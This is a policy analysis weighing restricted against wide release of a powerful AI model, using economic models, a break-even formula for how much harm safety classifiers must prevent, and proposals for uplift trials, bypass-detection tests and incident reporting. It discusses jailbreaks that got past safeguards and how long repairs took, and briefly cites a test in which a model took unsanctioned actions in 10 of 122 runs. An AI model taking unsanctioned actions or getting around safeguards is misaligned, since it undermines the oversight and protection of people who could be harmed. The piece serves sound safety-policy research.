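American startups and large companies are adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to a November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists the chairs' examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk, warn that replacing the models later would take years, and want to keep them out of federal contract work. Three companies don't show how common the practice is, but the large price differences that AISI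 found in its hacking tests make the trend easy to believe.

This competition limits how much a developer can charge for a controlled model and how inconvenient its controls can be. If a classifier blocks an honest security tester too often, the tester may move to an open model that no developer monitors. The developer then loses a customer without making the public any safer. Restriction has a similar effect on companies that can't get access at all.

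*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places grow faster. That risk is real, but the argument is also convenient for a company that would have to follow the rules.

### The seller as judge of its own controls

Anthropic's amended filing shows the scale of the conflict between enforcement and sales. Customers that the company had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms produced 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

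Much of this may have nothing to do with dangerous misuse, since a customer can break commercial terms in harmless ways. Anthropic doesn't expect to lose all of it. But it told investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, so the people who decide how strictly to enforce the rules know that their decisions can affect revenue.

The pressure to sell will probably increase. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A company with too few processors loses little by declaring a model too dangerous to release, but once it has paid for plenty of them, every month of restriction leaves expensive machines underused. The commercial bias can therefore favour either policy, and may shift from one to the other without any new evidence about the model.

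Anthropic's legal structure is meant to resist this. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect and remove a majority of the board. This is more protection than an ordinary company offers. However, Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees can together overrule it.

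Selling shares to the public adds one outside check, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But securities law protects investors' money. It doesn't give a hospital that an attacker might target with the model any say over the model's release, and it doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree that the controls are good enough.

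## What the choice depends on and how to measure it

Developers have their own revenue at stake when they decide on releases, so what would be best for society is worth working out separately. Economists have treated this as a question of how fast people should adopt a technology that is very useful but may do serious harm. Three models give different answers, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about how people discover the harm.

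### Three economic models

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, some industries can't switch back, and the damage there continues. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will happen, but it seems less likely as time passes without one.

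In their example, people initially put the chance of a disaster at 20%, and the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, their estimate would fall to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries switch first and add others as confidence grows. With a 50% chance that an industry can't switch back, and damage of one to five times an industry's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits to come.

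These figures aren't a timetable for AI. The model's planner controls every user, whereas one developer's delay doesn't stop its rivals. According to the paper, faster adoption can also become the best choice if regulation or something else prevents misuse, as runtime controls are meant to do.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm by using the technology. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 35% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. One period of use has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4, so a regulator who looked only at that period would not allow it. But a period of full use also reveals whether the harm is real. There is a 65% chance that the technology is safe and the regulator can allow it again. If a benefit in the second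 period counts for 90% of one today, the option of allowing it again is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, which is more than the expected loss of 0.4.

That calculation assumes the regulator can withdraw a harmful technology. If it can't, there is a 35% chance of a further net loss of 3, which brings the total to about −0.76. With these numbers, it is best not to adopt the technology at all. If the chance of harm were only 20%, the regulator should start at about 69% of full use. That would give it a good chance of noticing the harm while limiting the part it couldn't undo.

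*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a compromise in which a developer first tries its system on a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to produce useful information, but each extra user raises that chance by less than the one before. For example, if a trial with 10,000 users were certain to produce useful information, and the chance were proportional to the square root of the number of users, a trial with 100 users would have a 10% chance and one with 2,500 users a 50% chance.

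Developers in this model are more optimistic than the public and bear only part of the harm. Making them pay for damage afterwards doesn't fully correct this, because a developer that thinks damage is unlikely also expects to pay little. A tax could correct for the optimism if the regulator knew what developers believed, but developers would have a reason to misreport their beliefs. The best policy is therefore for the regulator to decide whether a trial is necessary, and then to use the results to choose between full release and withdrawal. In the 2023 version of the paper, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro recommended combining compulsory trials with liability for harm when testing is cheap.

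Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of this kind of trial. The trial was unusual because Anthropic chose partners it trusted to defend important software. Their use could show what Mythos Preview was able to find, but it gave very little evidence of what criminals would do with the model.

| Model | How people discover harm | Can they undo adoption? | Recommended policy |
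|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology | Not always | Slow adoption, starting where damage would be smallest |
| Gans | By using it | Examines both cases | Faster adoption if they can; a mixed answer if they can't |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | By using it, though a limited number of users may be enough | Yes | A trial when the risk is uncertain, then release or withdrawal |

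### How people discover harm

Gans traces most of the disagreement to an assumption about how harm becomes clear. If it becomes clear with time alone, for example because a laboratory keeps testing the technology (which Gans calls "lab learning"), restricting use doesn't slow down learning. If it becomes clear only through use, restriction delays both the harm and learning about it.

In 2026, Anthropic's own tests showed that Mythos Preview could write exploits, while public use revealed the five scientists whose research could have supported biological weapons. A developer that defends a release by saying it will learn from use should therefore name the harm it expects to learn about and explain why tests wouldn't reveal it.

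Lab learning works well when a product behaves in the laboratory much as it does outside, so it suits drugs and building materials. Gans expects it to work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Attackers do this deliberately, so laboratory tests are better at measuring what a model can do than at predicting how people will misuse it.

Whether people can undo adoption matters almost as much. The reversible case is a fair approximation for much ordinary cybercrime, but biological weapons are much closer to the irreversible case, which weakens the argument for learning through use.

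*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both by waiting and by use. Some side effects appear only after a technology has been in use for long enough. The model assumes that growth in use is irreversible and that the regulator doesn't know exactly how a company learns or how much it cares about harm to others. Under these assumptions, an *adaptive speed limit* gives the regulator the best guaranteed result. This is a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence arrives, and the company may always expand more slowly than the cap allows. For example, the cap might allow an AI model 10,000 users in the first month and 100,000 in the second if no serious problem appears.

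A speed limit is an attractive compromise between the two policies, but the regulator needs at least rough estimates of the benefits and harms to set one.

### A break-even formula

A simple comparison shows which estimates matter most. Each amount below is for one month, in a common unit such as millions of dollars.

- *B* is the benefit to society of wide release.
- *R* is the benefit of restricted release.
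- *F* is the cost of the controls, including the harmless work they block.
- *H* is the harm that wide release would do without controls.
- *L* is the harm that occurs under restricted release.
- *c* is the share of *H* that the controls prevent.

Wide release is worth *B* − *F* − (1 − *c*)*H* and restricted release is worth *R* − *L*. Wide release is therefore better when

*c* > 1 − (*B* − *F* − *R* + *L*) / *H*.

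Suppose *B* is 100, *F* is 10, *R* is 30 and *L* is 5. The amount in brackets is then 65. If *H* is 400, the controls have to prevent more than 83.75% of the harm. If *H* is 4,000, they have to prevent more than about 98.4%.

Controls that normally prevent 99% of the harm pass both tests as long as no one bypasses them. Suppose they are bypassed for a fraction *d* of the year and fail completely during that time. They then prevent 0.99 × (1 − *d*) of the harm on average. With *H* at 4,000, this stays above the threshold only if *d* is below about 0.63%, or 2.3 days a year.

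| Monthly harm without controls (*H*) | Share that controls must prevent | Days of complete failure allowed each year, if controls otherwise prevent 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | All year |
| 400 | 83.75% | 56 |
| 4,000 | 98.4% | 2.3 |
| 40,000 | 99.8% | None, because 99% is already too little |

Repairing Fable 5 in June took about two and a half weeks. If attackers had been able to use a complete bypass for that long, and *H* was 4,000, the bypass would have used up nearly eight years of the allowance. However, the Amazon researchers' bypass was narrow. A bypass that exposed only a tenth of the harm could last about 23 days a year without exceeding the allowance. Whether a jailbreak is narrow or universal therefore matters as much as the speed of repair.

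The cost of the controls has less effect on the required share, but it can matter when the margin is small. If *F* doubled to 20, the 2.3 days would fall to 1.4.

People will disagree about *H* by a factor of ten or more, especially for biological weapons. If 400 and 4,000 seem equally likely, the right figure is their average, 2,200, which gives a threshold of about 97%. Averaging the two thresholds instead would give 91%, which is too low because it underweights the case in which most of the harm occurs.

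### Harm prevented and requests blocked

Using a classifier's block rate as *c* would be a mistake. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model. Ninety-nine are amateurs who would each do 1 unit of harm, and one is an expert who would do 301 units. A classifier that stops all the amateurs but not the expert stops 99% of the attackers but only about 25% of the harm, which is far below the threshold when *H* is 400. Most published results on Fable's safeguards count attempts, requests or tasks, so they are little help in estimating *c* unless someone also estimates how much harm each success would do.

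*H* should include only harm that results from uplift, so as downloadable models catch up, both *H* and the share of it that controls have to prevent fall. A developer could therefore reasonably restrict a model in April and release it in September with the same controls. *H* can also rise again without any change to the model if users find better ways to use it.

The comparison should leave out harm that happens under either policy, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, unless one policy makes such incidents more likely than the other.

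### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each month separately, so it leaves out the value of what a developer learns in one month for later ones. With *H* at 400 and controls that prevent 80% of the harm, wide release is worse than restriction by 15 a month. If three months of public use helped the developer raise *c* from 80% to 90%, wide release would then be better by 25 a month and make up the earlier loss of 45 in less than two months. This benefit counts in favour of wide release only if the developer couldn't have learned the same thing from red-teaming or a small trial.

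It also treats harm as finished at the end of the month. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares controlled access with the release of downloadable weights, and counts permanent losses separately from ongoing misuse. The same approach works here. If wide release is better by 25 a month but carries an expected permanent loss of 600, the monthly gains take two years to offset that loss, and by then the model will be long out of date.

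The third omission is other developers. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a similar one elsewhere. A state or a rich criminal group may be able to steal weights, copy a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary, but a small hospital can do none of these. Suppose well-funded attackers take six months on average to find a substitute and small defenders take two years, with each group's chance of finding one staying constant over time. After a year of restriction, only about 14% of those attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 61% of the defenders.

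This is a serious problem for restriction, but not a decisive one. Casual attackers have even fewer alternatives than small defenders, so uncontrolled release would give them nearly the full benefit of the model. Controls can stop many casual attackers, while neither policy does much against an expert who already has something just as good. Wide release with controls therefore looks best when most of the remaining harm would come from casual attackers and the controls stop them reliably. Restriction looks better when the danger comes from skilled attackers who can bypass the controls but can't yet get a comparable model elsewhere.

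Commey also shows that modeling without measurements can't establish much about which policy is best. The paper compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public weights, public weights with safeguards, and public weights with minimal restrictions. Controlled access was best in 18% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. That share fell to 8% with narrower ranges for the assumptions and rose to 32% with wider ones. These percentages depend on which values the analyst chose to try, so they aren't probabilities that controlled access is right.

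### Uplift trials with safeguards on

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

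In the AI group, 5.2% of people completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did better on some measures. They generally got further through each task, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6.

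The trial suggests that *H* from complete novices was modest in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about late 2026, because models have improved a great deal since then, and it doesn't cover people with laboratory training. The trial used models without safety classifiers, so it provides no estimate of *c*.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. These results differ greatly from those of the laboratory trial, which suggests that written answers are a poor basis for estimating *H*, since a person who knows the right procedure can still fail to carry it out.

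In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. That is a bad sign for the safeguards of 2025, but it doesn't measure *c* either, because the study didn't compare the same models with and without safeguards, and Anthropic has since made its classifiers much stricter.

A better trial would have three groups: one with only the internet, one with an unprotected model, and one with the same model behind its usual controls. If 10% of the first group succeeded, 30% of the second and 12% of the third, the unprotected model would add 20 percentage points and the protected one only 2, so the controls would have removed 90% of the uplift.

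Such a trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success from 6% to 12%. It would also need harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. A good classifier should allow these tasks, so the developer would have to make a special version that treats them as forbidden. The trial should include trained biologists as well as novices, and let participants try to get past the controls, because real attackers would.

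The same design costs less to run for hacking, since researchers can use simulated networks and automated attackers. Anthropic's own automated attacker completed only 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5's safeguards on. The comparison still needs the same test on the same model with the safeguards off. Preferably, an outside group would run both tests on harder tasks.

### From bypass to repair

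The number of bad days in a year depends on how often attackers find a bypass and how long each one lasts. Four complete bypasses lasting three days each would cause 12 bad days, about five times the allowance in the example with *H* at 4,000. To estimate the yearly number, a company would need to record when each bypass first worked, when someone first used it for harm, when staff noticed it, and when they blocked it.

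The figures from 2026 cover only parts of this timeline. Anthropic's two and a half weeks began with a report from other people, and OpenAI's 11 days were the time it took to stop its agents in internal tests. Neither figure measures how long a criminal could use a jailbreak on a public model without being noticed.

Unannounced tests with new jailbreaks could help measure how quickly staff notice bypasses, but outsiders would need to run many of them. If staff noticed 15 of 20 planted bypasses within a day, the true rate of detection within a day would probably be between 53% and 89%. That range is uncomfortably wide for a system that has to limit its failures to 2.3 days a year.

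A year with no detected bypasses is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the company would notice every bypass, that result is consistent with an underlying rate of up to three a year. If it would notice only some of them, the result is consistent with even higher rates.

### Access by lottery

Staggered rollouts could show how much people gain from a model. When more qualified organisations apply for access than a developer can admit at once, the developer could choose the order by lottery. After three months, researchers would compare the organisations that got in with those still waiting. They could measure hours saved, flaws fixed and successful attacks on each group's systems. Without a lottery, the first organisations to get access tend to be large and well staffed, and would probably have done better even without the model.

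Revenue is a poor substitute for this measurement. If a company pays $20 for work that is worth $100 to it, the developer's accounts show only a fifth of the benefit. Comparing the two groups also leaves out some benefits, because repairing a flaw in a shared library protects organisations in both. Researchers would have to count such repairs separately.

A lottery can also help estimate *F*, because the cost of blocked work is harder to find in a company's accounts than the cost of extra computing. A developer could give a random half of its verified customers a narrower safety margin and compare how much work each half completed. It shouldn't do this with biology requests that could lead to irreversible harm.

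Staggered access is much less useful for measuring *H*, because the victims of an attack are usually not the people who have the model. A criminal in the first group can attack a hospital in the second. But each stage of a rollout can show how many users it took for a serious problem to appear. Over several releases, those records would show whether a trial of 1,000 people is usually enough to find serious problems or whether they keep appearing at a million. Guerreiro and colleagues' argument for limited trials depends on which is true.

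### Patch rates by access date

Restricted release is best justified when defenders use the head start to repair their systems. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this as a race. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and distribute a patch, and wait for users to install it. If both sides get the same AI model at once, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. Giving it to defenders first gives them a temporary advantage. In this game, early access for defenders is better than both immediate public release and withholding the model from everyone.

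The result is plausible, but Landolt and colleagues obtained their estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of language models. Actual repair times would be a stronger test. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes before attackers get a substitute and before the general release:

*P* = *a* / (*a* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *s*)*w*))

Here *a* is the rate at which defenders finish their repairs, *s* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *w* is the length of the head start. Suppose attackers need five months on average to find a substitute and the head start is three months. If defenders need two months on average, they have a 63% chance of finishing in time. If they need a year, the chance is 17%, and even an unlimited head start would raise it only to 29%, so extending a restriction is a poor way to compensate for slow repairs.

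Researchers could test this by recording when each organisation got access, when it fixed each flaw and when users installed the fixes. They would compare these dates with those for similar software whose owners had to wait for access. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported by November, but without a comparison group it is hard to say how many they would have fixed anyway.

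The researchers must also keep unfixed flaws in their data. Anthropic's average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw can include only fixed flaws, and such an average can be short even when most reported flaws are still unfixed.

### Incident reports with usage totals

Companies and governments published many accounts of incidents in 2026, but a count of incidents is hard to interpret without usage figures. Suppose a public model is involved in 30 serious incidents over 100 million sessions, and a restricted one in 3 over 1 million. If the incidents are equally bad, the public model does ten times as much total harm, but the restricted model's incident rate is ten times as high. An estimate of harm should use the total, but the rate is more useful for judging how well the controls work, provided that the users and tasks are similar.

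The UK institute's report on its own tests is a good example because it gives both the number of runs with unsanctioned actions (10) and the total number of runs (122). A company could publish similar figures every quarter, with separate totals for internal, partner and public use. It should also report how serious each incident was and whether the model gave the attacker anything that other tools couldn't.

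Incident reports will omit whatever the company doesn't notice. Planting test incidents can help correct for this. If staff detect 60% of the planted incidents and report 30 real ones, the true number is probably nearer 50. This correction works only if the planted incidents are about as hard to notice as the real ones, and a skilled attacker's incidents will usually be harder to detect than the planted ones.

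### Results that would count against each policy

| Evidence | Against wide release | Against restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials | People with the protected model do nearly as well at harmful tasks as people with the unprotected one | Even the unprotected model adds little to existing tools, or the controls remove nearly all of what it adds |
| Bypass and repair times | Complete bypasses last longer each year than the break-even calculation allows | Staff repeatedly find and close planted bypasses well within that limit |
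| Access by lottery | Organisations with the new model gain little over those that use older ones | Organisations that are still waiting lose a great deal, including through attacks they could have prevented |
| Patch rates | Early access leads to many more repairs before attackers have a similar model | Early access hardly changes when users are protected |
| Incident reports | Serious misuse rises with the number of users despite the controls | Most serious harm comes from internal or partner use, and restriction does not reduce it |

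These results could support restricting some of a model's abilities while releasing others. For instance, good patch rates might justify restricting exploit writing for a few months, while the lottery showed that delaying the model's ordinary coding abilities did more harm than good.

A company should choose its limits before it sees the results, because otherwise it could explain away almost any result. Commey recommends that each release decision state its time horizon, the groups it affects and the events that would reopen it. Such events could include a new foreign model, a large fall in the cost of running a model, or defenders' failure to install the protections they had promised. The same rule should apply to a decision to keep a model restricted, which can otherwise continue for months because nobody has set a review date.
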